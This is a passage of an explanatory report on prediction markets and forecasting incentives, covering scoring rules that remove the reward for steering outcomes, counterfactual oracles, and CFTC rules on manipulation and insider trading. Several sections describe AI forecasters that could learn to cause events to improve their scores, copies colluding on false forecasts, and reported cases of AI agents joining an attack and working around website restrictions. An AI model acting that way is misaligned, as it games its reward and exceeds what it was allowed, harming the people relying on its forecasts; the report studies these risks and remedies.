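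Training models to give answers people prefer caused part of the correlation between the agents' errors, raising it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, so mixing them helped, but ten agents would still be equivalent to only about two independent ones. The quiz was built around common misconceptions, which probably made the agents' errors more alike than they would be on ordinary forecasts.

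This experiment suggests that a false report that fools one trading agent could fool many others, which would make prices easier to manipulate. It didn't test steering, because none of the agents could affect the answers. But if agents also tend to think of the same ways to influence an event, hundreds of them could push it in the same direction without communicating.

### Has an AI system done this?

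A limited search of research preprints from 2025 onward found no documented case of an AI system causing an event in order to improve a forecast or win a bet, and no experiment testing whether language models would learn to do so. The search didn't cover news reports or the wider web.

The lack of known cases of steering is only mildly reassuring. Most forecasting models were trained on questions whose outcomes were already settled, so they could not have influenced them, and the agents in published trading experiments had few ways to influence events. Successful steering might also be hard to recognize, since it would look like a good forecast.

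AI agents have acted outside their assigned tasks in settings other than forecasting. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on an outside company, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions. Such agents might also try to influence an event they were forecasting, and training could then reinforce the attempt.

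Researchers could test this without affecting real events by training a language model to forecast launches at a simulated company, rewarding it for accuracy, and letting it email the simulated staff. A second model would get the same training, except that its emails would never arrive. If the first model learned to write emails that would delay or speed up launches and the second didn't, the reward for accuracy would be the likely cause.

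## How can forecasters be scored or trained without a reward for steering?

An ordinary scoring rule rewards steering because a forecaster scores higher, on average, when the event is easier to predict. Researchers have tried increasing the penalty for dishonest forecasts, removing the gain from making events more predictable, and scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. Most of these remedies deal with the influence of the published forecast, so few would stop an AI agent that can also affect the event in other ways, such as by emailing the release team.

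### Making small lies expensive

With an influence of 0.4, the Lab X forecaster does best under the quadratic score by reporting 80 percent, although 60 percent is the only accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can make this error as small as desired by choosing a different proper scoring rule.

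Their rules use an exponential function. In a simple version, a forecaster who reports p earns e^(kp) × (1 + k(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(kp) × (1 − kp) if it doesn't. The best report then satisfies

p − f(p) = a / k,

where a is the forecaster's influence and k is a number the designer picks. With k = 40, the Lab X forecaster reports 61.7 percent and the true chance is 60.7 percent, so the error falls from 12 points to one.

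The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Suppose the designer scales the payments so that overstating the chance by one percentage point costs the forecaster one cent when the true chance is 50 percent.

| True chance | Cost of overstating it by one point |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00005 cents |
| 50% | 1 cent |
| 60% | 55 cents |
| 75% | $220 |
| 90% | $89,000 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has this problem, even if the forecasts all lie between 25 and 75 percent. Few people would pay a human forecaster on this scale. An AI model trained on it might learn to forecast likely events well and unlikely ones badly, because mistakes about unlikely events would barely lower its score.

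With three or more outcomes, such as a release in June, in July or later, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential rule works by making the penalty for lying large compared with the gain from a more predictable event. With three outcomes, the forecaster can shift its report towards other probabilities that would earn the same score if they were true. The penalty for this kind of lie is fairly small, and the lie raises the forecaster's score if readers react by making the event more predictable. However, the proof shows only that an error of roughly a tenth of a percentage point is unavoidable for an influence of 0.1, so a rule that keeps errors down to a point or two might still exist.

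Even a rule that produced only accurate forecasts would let the forecaster choose among them when more than one forecast would be accurate. In the bank-run example, the quadratic rule gives the same score to the accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent. The exponential rule gives higher forecasts a better score, so the forecaster would announce about 90 percent and probably cause the run. A designer could reverse the rule to favor 10 percent, but would have to know in advance which outcome was bad.

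### Audits and repeated events

Chan found that if accuracy also affects a forecaster's pay, an auditor's penalty for misreporting reduces the lie but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the expected penalty is 5 times the square of the misreport, on a scale where the worst possible accuracy penalty is 1. The Lab X forecaster would then report 60.8 percent instead of 80 percent.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit to deter lying. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable launch, and reports 60 percent to avoid the penalty. But the auditor has to know roughly what the honest forecast would have been, in which case the company hardly needs the forecaster. Chan also doubts that the idea would work for AI systems, because it is unclear how an audit could penalize one. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward in training, but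 would still need a reliable auditor.

Repeated events can take the auditor's place. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating how far a forecast was from the true chance, then penalizing only that error. If a forecaster gives the same forecast f for n similar launches and a share s of them happen on time, the penalty is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the part of the penalty that comes from the launches being hard to predict. If six of ten launches happen on time, a forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.013 and a forecast of 60 percent gets a bonus of 0.027. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance has an average penalty of zero, whatever that chance is, so making launches more predictable doesn't improve the forecaster's average score.

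The formula needs at least two similar events, so it doesn't work for a single election or product launch. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the true chance of the event. A forecaster unsure whether launches succeed 50 or 70 percent of the time could still improve its score by blocking all of them, since it would then know that the success rate is zero.

### Forecasting each option separately

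A forecast can also avoid influencing its own accuracy by making a separate prediction for each possible reaction. In the Covid example, the government's response proved any single forecast wrong. But "many cases without social distancing, few cases with it" is accurate whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the action it is conditional on.

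The actions therefore have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If the forecaster predicts she won't enjoy one, she may go there anyway but order something cheap, which makes the prediction come true.

Conditional forecasts create a further problem because nobody can check a forecast about the option not taken, as the choice between a June and a July launch showed. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike gives the forecaster the right incentives. They also found that in a decision market, where several people trade on each option's likely outcome, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

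In 2011 Yiling Chen and colleagues found that choosing at random some of the time avoids this problem. Suppose the executives pick the month with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other month 5 percent of the time. They also divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the choice they made, so the score is multiplied by 20 when they pick the less likely month.

| Report | June's contribution | July's contribution | Average total |
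|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (June 50%, July 25%) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Lie about June (June 20%, July 25%) | 0.32 | 0.625 | 0.945 |

Changing the executives' choice no longer helps the forecaster, because each month contributes the same amount on average, however likely they are to pick it. Without the division, the lie would still score higher, averaging 0.61 against 0.51 for honesty. In a market run this way, traders expect the same payoff as they would from a separate prediction market on each option, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). They don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

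In this example, the random choices lower the average chance of reaching a million users from 50 to 48.75 percent, which a company might accept. Random choices would be much harder to accept if one option were releasing a dangerous model. Hudson doubts that people would carry out a very bad option because a random draw selected it. Choosing that option extremely rarely doesn't help much in training an AI system, because the system would need an enormous number of examples to learn from it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores a way to avoid random choices by using other people's forecasts in place of outcomes that nobody observes.

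### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution lets the executives always take the best option. They ask two forecasters and reward each one with its accuracy score minus the other's. If the executives choose an option that is easier to predict, both accuracy scores rise equally and the difference doesn't change. The forecasters therefore have no reason to prefer July just because it is more predictable.

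The executives also have to use the forecasts in the right way. In one version, they believe whichever forecaster is more optimistic about each month. Suppose both claim that June has a 20 percent chance, so that the executives would choose July and both forecasters would score zero. If B instead gives an honest forecast of 50 percent, the executives choose June, where B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.32, so B wins by 0.18. If A exaggerates July's chances to 90 percent, the executives choose July, and B again wins by being honest. Either kind of lie gives the rival a chance to win, so in equilibrium the executives choose the better month and both forecasts for it are accurate.

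Forecasts for the other month may still be wrong, though neither forecaster gains by lying. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives these incentives. The method is practical even with many options, since a company could find the best of 1,000 in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

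He tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight possible actions. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the action the simulated decision-maker took and much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. This is encouraging, but the training directly calculated how each forecast would change the decision, whereas a language model would have to learn this on its own.

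The proof assumes that both forecasters have the same information. If A knows much more than B about June, A can expect to beat B on June, so it has an incentive to get the executives to choose June even if July is better. In one version of Hudson's experiment, the two forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so they disagreed somewhat. The method still worked, although this is a mild test of unequal knowledge.

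Collusion is a less obvious risk. The two scores always add up to zero, so A and B neither gain nor lose in total by agreeing on a lie. Two copies of the same AI system might give the same false forecast for some other reason, and the only deterrent would be the 0.18 that each could gain by deviating alone. Copies that expect each other to behave identically may not see that as a real opportunity. But coordination can also help. If executives average the forecasts of three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to change the decision alone, and Hudson's guarantee then requires the honest ones to be able to act together.

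### Paying for good results

A company can also align the forecaster's incentives with its own by using a score that Boeken and colleagues describe, which is based on how well the decision turns out. Suppose the forecaster earns $1 if the product reaches a million users, and expects to earn 50 cents on average from a June launch and 25 cents from a July launch. It then has an incentive to get the executives to choose June.

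This score doesn't require accuracy, because a forecast of 90 percent for June leads to the same choice as an honest 50 percent. The company can fix that by adding a small accuracy bonus. If it knows that the options differ by at least 20 percentage points, a bonus of up to 20 cents rewards honesty about June without making July worth choosing.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) apply a similar idea to experts who can interfere with the event, and work out which proper scoring rules never reward them for acts that harm the organization paying for the forecast. Suppose an engineer at Lab X forecasts the June launch and loses $100 times her Brier penalty. If the launch has a 60 percent chance of happening, an honest forecast costs her $24 on average, but she would lose nothing if she sabotaged the launch and forecast zero.

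A $100 bonus for an on-time launch removes the forecaster's incentive to sabotage it. Her average pay is then $36 if she forecasts honestly and leaves the launch alone, and nothing if she sabotages it. A smaller bonus wouldn't always be enough, because when an on-time launch is already very unlikely, she could still gain by making sure it doesn't happen.

But Shi and colleagues show that with n people involved, such a scheme may have to pay roughly n times as much as an ordinary one. If ten engineers could each delay the launch, the company needs to offer ten bonuses, whereas an ordinary market can pay just once for their combined information. The scheme also rewards an engineer for skipping a safety test to meet the date, unless the company reduces the bonus when the product turns out to be unsafe. Hudson considers the need for such adjustments a serious obstacle for AI systems, because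 people find it very hard to specify everything they value.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, that can't earn reward by influencing its readers. Before anyone sees an answer, a random draw determines whether it is hidden. If it is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The paper calls this a counterfactual oracle, because its best answer is always what would happen if nobody read it.

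One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned to forecast almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody read the forecast, but its published forecasts were too low. If a company would have made 20 with no forecast published, the network forecast 20, and publishing that number raised the profit to 26. A forecast of 35 would have been accurate, because readers' reactions would have raised the profit to 35.

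The answers are therefore most useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the predictions and stop them from coming true. A depositor who wants to know whether her bank will survive after everyone has read the forecast needs an answer that accounts for how readers will react.

In theory, hiding one answer in a million would be enough, because the oracle gets no reward for the others. But it also learns only from the hidden answers. Suppose it makes 500 forecasts a day and needs 10,000 scored forecasts to become good, about the number of Polymarket questions in one of the training runs described earlier.

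| Share of answers hidden | Scored forecasts per day | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 55 years |
| 1% | 5 | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 50 | 200 days |

Training on settled questions first would greatly shorten this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a version that hides answers only inside the oracle's model of the world. Users then always get a real answer, but the oracle's forecasts are only as accurate as that model.

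Hiding an answer also has to remove its influence completely. If users respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may start forecasting how people will react to the second one's answer. Several companies that hide answers at different times could have the same problem, because each oracle would learn from events that the others had influenced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that the safety of these designs depends partly on how several oracles interact. The method also doesn't suit some questions, such as whether a medical treatment works, because an oracle can learn the answer only if somebody tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

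### Holding the outcome fixed

A developer can publish every forecast and still avoid rewarding influence by changing how training assigns credit. After each event, the developer holds the outcome fixed and moves the forecast in the direction that would have improved its score. With the Brier score, a forecast of probability p moves up in proportion to 1 − p if the event happens and down in proportion to p if it doesn't. These moves balance on average only when p equals the event's true chance once p has been published, so training can settle only at such a fixed point.

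Suppose the Lab X forecaster, with an influence of 0.4, starts by announcing 100 percent. The true chance becomes 76 percent, so the developer corrects the forecast to 76. Publishing 76 percent lowers the true chance to 66 percent, and further corrections bring the forecast to 63, 61 and finally 60 percent. Ordinary scoring would instead reward the forecaster for settling at 80 percent.

When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that starts at 50 percent falls to 10 percent, while one that starts at 70 percent rises to 90 percent. The second forecaster doesn't choose the bank run to improve its score, but the bank fails as often as it would if the forecaster had. If no accurate forecast exists, as in the Covid example, full corrections make the forecast jump between 0 and 100 percent forever.

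Oesterheld and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning can bring back the reward for steering, because a report can get credit for making the event more predictable. Comparing several reports on the same outcome removes much, but not all, of that credit. Choosing training settings by their total score can also bring the incentive back.

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Training it on a fixed set of data would give it no reward for steering, but readers could still react to its answers. A developer would have to decide whether it should forecast what will happen after people read its answer or what would happen if nobody read it. In the first case, more than one answer could be accurate.

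### Which remedies work on an agent that can act?

Under ordinary scoring, the Lab X forecaster improves its expected score by 0.385 if it sends an email that raises the chance of a June launch from 60 to 95 percent. Hiding its forecast doesn't remove this incentive, because the email makes the launch more predictable whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

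Zero-sum competition removes the gain from sending the email if the rival forecaster knows about it, since both will then forecast 95 percent. But if the email is secret, the rival still forecasts 60 percent and the sender wins by 0.245, so the competition rewards secret influence.

| Remedy | Steering through the forecast | Steering through other acts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential scoring rules | Nearly stops exaggeration about yes-or-no events | Still rewarded |
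| Flat pay with audits | Stops it if the auditor knows the honest forecast | Stops it on the same condition |
| Penalizing only the estimated error | Stops it for repeated events | Stops it if the forecaster knows the true chances |
| Random choice between options | Stops lies meant to change the decision | Still rewarded |
| Zero-sum competition | Stops it if the forecasters have the same information | Still rewarded if the act is secret |
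| Scoring only unread answers | Stops it | Still rewarded |
| Holding the outcome fixed | Removes the reward, but may settle on a harmful forecast | Depends on whether training also rewards acts |
| Paying for good results | Rewards influence that leads to good results | Rewards helpful acts and discourages harmful ones |

Holding the outcome fixed is simple when the forecaster produces only a number. But if training also rewards an agent for searches that lead to good forecasts, it would also reward an email sent to bring the forecast about. A developer could avoid this by training the agent's research only on questions that are already settled, then updating only its forecasts on open ones.

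Rewarding an agent for good results addresses harmful acts most directly, but it gives the agent a goal in the world, which many people hoped to avoid by building a system that only forecasts. For example, if the developer measures success by the number of users, the agent has a reason to create fake accounts. An agent that only needs to forecast is probably safer if it can read but not send messages, publish text or trade.

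## Which market rules make it harder to profit from causing an outcome?

Better training can remove an AI forecaster's reward for steering, but it does nothing about a trader who holds 20,000 shares in a launch, because the trader's reward comes from the contract. As before, influencing an event pays when

N(q′ − q) > c + rF.

Causing an outcome is profitable only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the act plus the expected penalty. Exchanges, regulators and employers can try to change each of these three amounts.

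### Limiting the payout

A position limit caps N, the number of shares a trader can hold. The manager at Lab X could drop the week of testing to raise the chance of a June release by 50 percentage points, at an expected cost of $7,000. With fewer than 14,000 shares, her expected gain would be less than that, so she would have no financial reason to do it.

The limit should apply to the number of shares rather than the money spent on them. A spending limit would be far too loose for unlikely events, as the table shows for a trader who spends $5,000 without moving the price.

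| Price of Yes | Shares bought | Profit if the trader forces "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | 100,000 | $95,000 |
| 20¢ | 25,000 | $20,000 |
| 50¢ | 10,000 | $5,000 |
| 80¢ | 6,250 | $1,250 |

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), describes suspicious bets that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by 31 January 2026. The bets cost $38,533, at about 7.4 cents a share, and made a profit of about $485,000.

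In March 2026 the CFTC asked the public whether and how to set position limits on event contracts, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). Bovada's $1,000 cap on the Super Bowl bet limited the pitch invader's own winnings, but his friends could win money by betting too.

Thin markets also limit payouts, since a large order soon drives up the price. All the outstanding contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's US platforms were worth less than $500 million in mid-2026, a small fraction of their trading volume. But the Maduro bets apparently had little effect on the price, so a thin market isn't reliable protection.

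A low limit for everyone would also make forecasts worse. Macey and Enriques cite a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which found that about 3 percent of accounts produced much of the market's accuracy. These traders were active in 78 markets on average and mostly analyzed public information faster or better than other people. Strict limits only for people who can influence the event would reduce accuracy less, but the exchange would have to know who those people are.

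### Refusing to list a contract

An exchange can avoid the problem by not offering the bet. US law requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (Core Principle 3). The word "readily" leaves room for judgment, because somebody could manipulate almost any event with enough effort. Exchanges must also prevent manipulation and disruptions to settlement, and enforce rules against abusive trading, according to *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

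The exchange can apply the test itself by certifying that a new contract complies and listing it without the CFTC's explicit approval, or it can ask for approval first. Either way, it gives CFTC staff an analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation.

This process is under strain. Exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reported complaints from older exchanges that prediction markets take advantage of self-certification. The dispute continued at a CFTC advisory committee meeting in August. Terry Duffy, who runs the exchange operator CME Group, cited 2,500 certifications that had gone unopposed, and the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called this fake news, according to Tupikova's *Duffy Cites 2,500 Unopposed Self-Certifications,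 Selig Calls It Fake News* (2026).

In March, CFTC staff interpreted Core Principle 3 to mean that contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as those on a referee's decisions, may carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the guidance covers all event contracts, although it mostly discusses sports.

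In September the CFTC gave a similar warning about "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a certain word. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, platforms must address the risk of manipulation before they list these contracts. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange had already demonstrated that risk by reading out, on an earnings call, the whole list of words that people had bet he would say.

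Macey and Enriques want a stricter rule for "corruption-prone" contracts, whose result a trader can materially influence, personally or through people the trader has influence over. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger. Since 1774, English law has refused to recognize a policy whose buyer has no interest in the insured person staying alive, whether or not the buyer commits murder. They would apply the same approach to corruption-prone contracts.

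The proposed rule would be a presumption against such contracts. An exchange could still list one if safeguards removed the influence, the stakes were trivial, or people needed the contract to protect themselves against a real risk. For example, the rule would allow bets on US interest rates, even though only twelve people vote on them, because businesses have good reasons to insure against a change.

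Another group of law professors, Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, would leave more contracts on the market and aggressively punish anyone who manipulates the outcome. Which approach is better depends largely on how easy manipulation is to detect. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for bettors. Pitchers miss the strike zone all the time, so a deliberate miss looks normal. An engineer's request for another week of testing looks normal too, which is a reason to refuse to list the contract or bar her from trading it rather than rely on punishment.

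But refusing to list a contract loses whatever its forecast was worth. Macey and Enriques think a forecast of a referee's next call is worth very little, and they are probably right. A forecast of when a powerful AI model will appear is more useful, for instance to a company that has to prepare its security for that model. Traders may also place the bet elsewhere. Core Principle 3 applies only to registered exchanges, and Polymarket built its business on an unregistered offshore platform.

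### Where the federal rules stand

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, that covers only contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity. In May 2024 the agency had proposed banning all such contracts. It withdrew that plan in February 2026 and proposed a softer test in June (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

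Under the new test, the CFTC first decides whether a contract "involves" one of the listed activities, which it does only if an event in that activity determines the payout. A contract on whether a war will begin would count, but one on the price of oil during the war presumably would not. If the contract counts, the agency then decides whether it is against the public interest. One factor in the June proposal was the potential misuse of confidential information. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes that, under the proposal, people could trade a contract before the agency ruled against it.

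The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, which will be February 2027 at the earliest. It will probably make little difference to bets on AI releases, because releasing a model is not one of the listed activities. Core Principle 3 remains the main federal limit on those contracts.

| CFTC action in late 2026 | Status on 5 December | Effect on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of exclusive authority over event contracts | Proposed in October | Would make federal rules matter more by excluding state regulators |
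| Reporting of trading data | Final; new reporting starts 29 January 2027 | Makes it easier to find who owns an account |
| Limits on advertising, bonuses and credit-card funding | Proposed on 3 December | Little direct effect |
| Public-interest test | Final; not yet in effect | Could remove some contracts on violence and crime |

Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the October proposal, and Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) carries the agency's announcement of the data rule.

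Congress has moved more slowly. By August 2026 its members had introduced at least eight bills on insider trading and related problems in prediction markets. Two of them, both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would ban federal officials and staff from trading on important non-public information. Neither would cover an engineer at an AI company. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. A House committee has also been investigating insider trading on Kalshi and Polymarket since May.

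### Keeping influential people out

An exchange can list a contract but bar the people who could change its result from trading it. In early 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket revised their rules to stop candidates from betting on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts tied to their employers. These rules are simpler to enforce than a ban on misusing confidential information, because the exchange only has to show who the trader is.

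Kalshi checks customers' names against public records, including the lists of paid campaign staff that candidates must file with the Federal Election Commission. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News that these checks had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026). Kalshi also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races.

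That is good evidence that the exchange can catch people who trade under their own names, but we can learn little from it about how often people get a friend to place the bet. AI companies, unlike campaigns, also don't have to publish their payrolls, so Kalshi would need to rely on social media, employment records or lists from the companies.

### Making the result harder to fake

A better method of settlement raises c, the cost of changing the result. Suppose a contract depends on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds instead of its final price. A trader who trades only in the last ten seconds has to push the price up by $120 to raise that average by $20. When Polymarket adopted such an average for its five-minute contract, the suspicious surge in trading largely disappeared.

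Using several sources can help in the same way. Suppose three thermometers near Paris all read 18°C, and somebody warms one of them to 22°C. A contract that uses only that thermometer settles at the wrong temperature. The average of all three rises to 19.3°C, but the median, the middle reading, stays at 18°C. The manipulator would have to warm a second thermometer to change the median.

The sources have to be independent, though. Three weather websites that copy one sensor offer no more protection than the sensor alone. Combining prices from several Bitcoin exchanges gave little protection for a similar reason.

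These changes protect how an outcome is measured, but they don't stop someone from changing the outcome itself. Even if a contract required five news agencies to confirm that Lab X released its model in June, an engineer could still delay the release until July.

### Raising the risk of punishment

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. This shows the exchange is looking harder, but not what share of manipulators it finds. The CFTC's new reporting rule will also require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make second accounts easier to spot, but it won't reveal a private agreement between friends.

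Polymarket's public records don't name wallet owners, but the platform can pass what it knows to the authorities, as it promised to do after the threats to Emanuel Fabian.

The main US fraud rule for these markets, CFTC Rule 180.1, prohibits deceptive schemes and trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to their company. But it does not ban trading just because one side knows more. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, the CFTC has traditionally let traders use non-public information they obtained lawfully. A wheat company, for example, may trade on what it knows about its own harvest.

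In April 2026 prosecutors brought the first US criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. They allege that Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, used classified information to bet on the operation against Maduro and made more than $409,000. He pleaded not guilty. The charges against the Google engineer followed a month later.

Court decisions have made some of these prosecutions harder. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a government agency's confidential plans are not "property" under two fraud laws. In 2025 the same court held that a company's confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. A lab's launch date would probably pass that test, since rivals would like to know it. But someone who controls an event, such as a candidate who bets that she will withdraw and then does, may not have misused anybody's information.

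The case of former congressman George Santos shows how small the penalties can be. According to the CFTC, he traded on Kalshi over whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, and posted misleading statements about his plans in order to move the price. In July he agreed to give up $17,570, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stay out of the market for three years. If the $17,570 was his profit, a trader facing only these payments would expect to make money whenever the chance of detection was below about 50 percent.

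Employers can impose larger penalties. The manager at Lab X valued her job at $150,000, more than eight times Santos's fine. A company can also dismiss someone without proving a crime, as OpenAI did.

However, a company policy that covers only confidential information would not cover an engineer who buys No shares when she knows nothing confidential about the launch, then finds a reason to delay it. A complete ban on betting on the employer's products, including through friends and relatives, would cover her, and the company would not have to prove what she knew when she bought the shares.

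### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

People who defend insider trading in prediction markets argue that these markets serve a different purpose from stock markets. Stock markets raise money for companies, and investors may demand better terms if insiders keep beating them. Prediction markets don't raise money, and Macey and Enriques argue that their only valuable product is the forecast, which usually improves when better-informed people trade.

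Their example is the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. In the hours before the announcement, the market price for the eventual winner rose from below 2 percent to above 70 percent. They see this as the market working properly and consider the suspected leak a problem for the Norwegian Nobel Institute to solve.

They want the authorities to enforce the existing rule against people who trade on secrets in breach of a duty of confidence, and they condemn the conduct alleged in the Van Dyke case. But they oppose a general ban on trading with non-public information, which would also catch someone who traded on a private opinion poll they had paid for. Turk and colleagues agree, so the two groups disagree more about what to do about manipulators than about informed traders.

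Opponents fear that letting people profit from secrets will encourage leaks. If a soldier's bet moves the price before a raid, the target can see the change. Jeff Probst, host of the television contest *Survivor*, has accused prediction markets of "incentivizing people to lie, cheat and steal to get ahead". Distrust of insiders may also drive ordinary bettors away and eventually make the forecasts worse. The CFTC asked for comments on both sides of this question in March, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*.

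The evidence on how much insiders trade is mixed. Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for accounts with implausibly good records, suspicious timing and a willingness to buy at almost any price. They flagged 967 of about 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. The flagged accounts made 0.2 percent of the trades by value, earned 1.3 percent of the profits and appeared in 6 percent of markets. But this method can easily miss someone who knows one secret and bets on it once.

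Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched much more broadly and flagged 210,718 cases of a wallet trading in a particular market. In the cases with a known result, the wallets had backed the winning side 75.0 percent of the time, barely more than the 74.4 percent implied by the prices they paid. In the most suspicious cases, the wallets earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while in the less suspicious ones they earned $52.8 million less. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that skill could explain some of this success, and that trading data can't prove a breach of duty.

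The finding about skilled traders weakens the case for tolerating insider trading. If about 3 percent of accounts produce much of the accuracy by analyzing public information, a well-enforced ban on corporate and government insiders should reduce accuracy fairly little. Few people could have made a better decision by learning the Nobel winner from insiders' trades a few hours early, and a few hours' warning of a military raid could get people killed.

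Letting insiders trade also gives a stake in the outcome to people who can change it. Macey and Enriques respond that exchanges shouldn't list contracts whose outcomes insiders control. That is reasonable for a contract on a referee's call, but for many contracts, some insiders can change the outcome while others only know it. With an AI launch, an exchange can't easily tell the employees who could change the date from the many more who only know it, so barring all of them from trading would be safer.

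Macey and Enriques are also not very worried about price manipulation, because a trader who pushes a price away from the truth usually loses money and the market soon corrects the error. The Manifold experiment is a strong counterexample, at least for small markets.

### A contract on a release date

If Kalshi listed the Lab X contract, a handful of people at Lab X would decide the result. CFTC staff warned about this situation in March. Under Macey and Enriques' presumption, Kalshi would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

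The market could bar everyone at Lab X from trading, limit each person to 2,000 shares, and define a release as a week of uninterrupted access for all paying subscribers. The last rule would stop a bettor from winning with a product page that is online for only an hour, but it wouldn't stop anyone from delaying the release.

Kalshi could also change how the contract pays. With an ordinary contract, a delay from 30 June to 1 July raises the value of a No share from zero to $1. A scaled contract could pay one cent for each day the release comes after 1 May, up to $1. The same delay would then add only one cent, so an engineer with 2,000 shares would gain $20 instead of $2,000. She would still gain from a long delay, but her managers would be more likely to question it.

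The remaining danger comes mostly from people who aren't Lab X employees or who trade through somebody else's account. An outside safety tester or a supplier of computing power might be able to delay the launch. If the tester's brother bought No shares, Kalshi and Lab X would probably have to share information to discover the connection. Lab X could give Kalshi a confidential list of everyone with power over the launch, including contractors, though it may not want to reveal who they are.

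### A contract on a leaderboard rank

A contract on which company tops Arena's leaderboard needs different protection, because members of the public can cast false votes. Barring the staff of AI companies and Arena from betting would not stop them. An outsider who rigs the votes can't be fired by Arena or an AI company, and may have no confidential information. Prosecutors could still argue that the false votes are part of a scheme to defraud other bettors.

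Averaging the scores over the final week would help against a sudden change, such as an update to the leaderboard minutes before the deadline. It would do little against somebody who had spent the previous month casting false votes. Using each model's median rank across Arena and two other rankings would be a stronger defense. But bettors would then be forecasting something slightly different, and would need to trust all three rankings.

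A position limit is more useful here than for a release date. Rigging the vote could cost from several hundred dollars to about $100,000, depending on Arena's defenses. If a share costs 25 cents, a limit of 2,000 shares caps the profit at $1,500. That would make the cheapest attack barely worth the risk and the expensive ones unprofitable, provided the rigger couldn't use many accounts.

Arena and the exchanges have the same difficulty as Kalshi and Lab X, because Arena has the voting records and the exchanges have the trading records. Accounts that vote as a group for one model might look like fans until someone notices that the same people bet on that model.

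### When an AI agent places the bet

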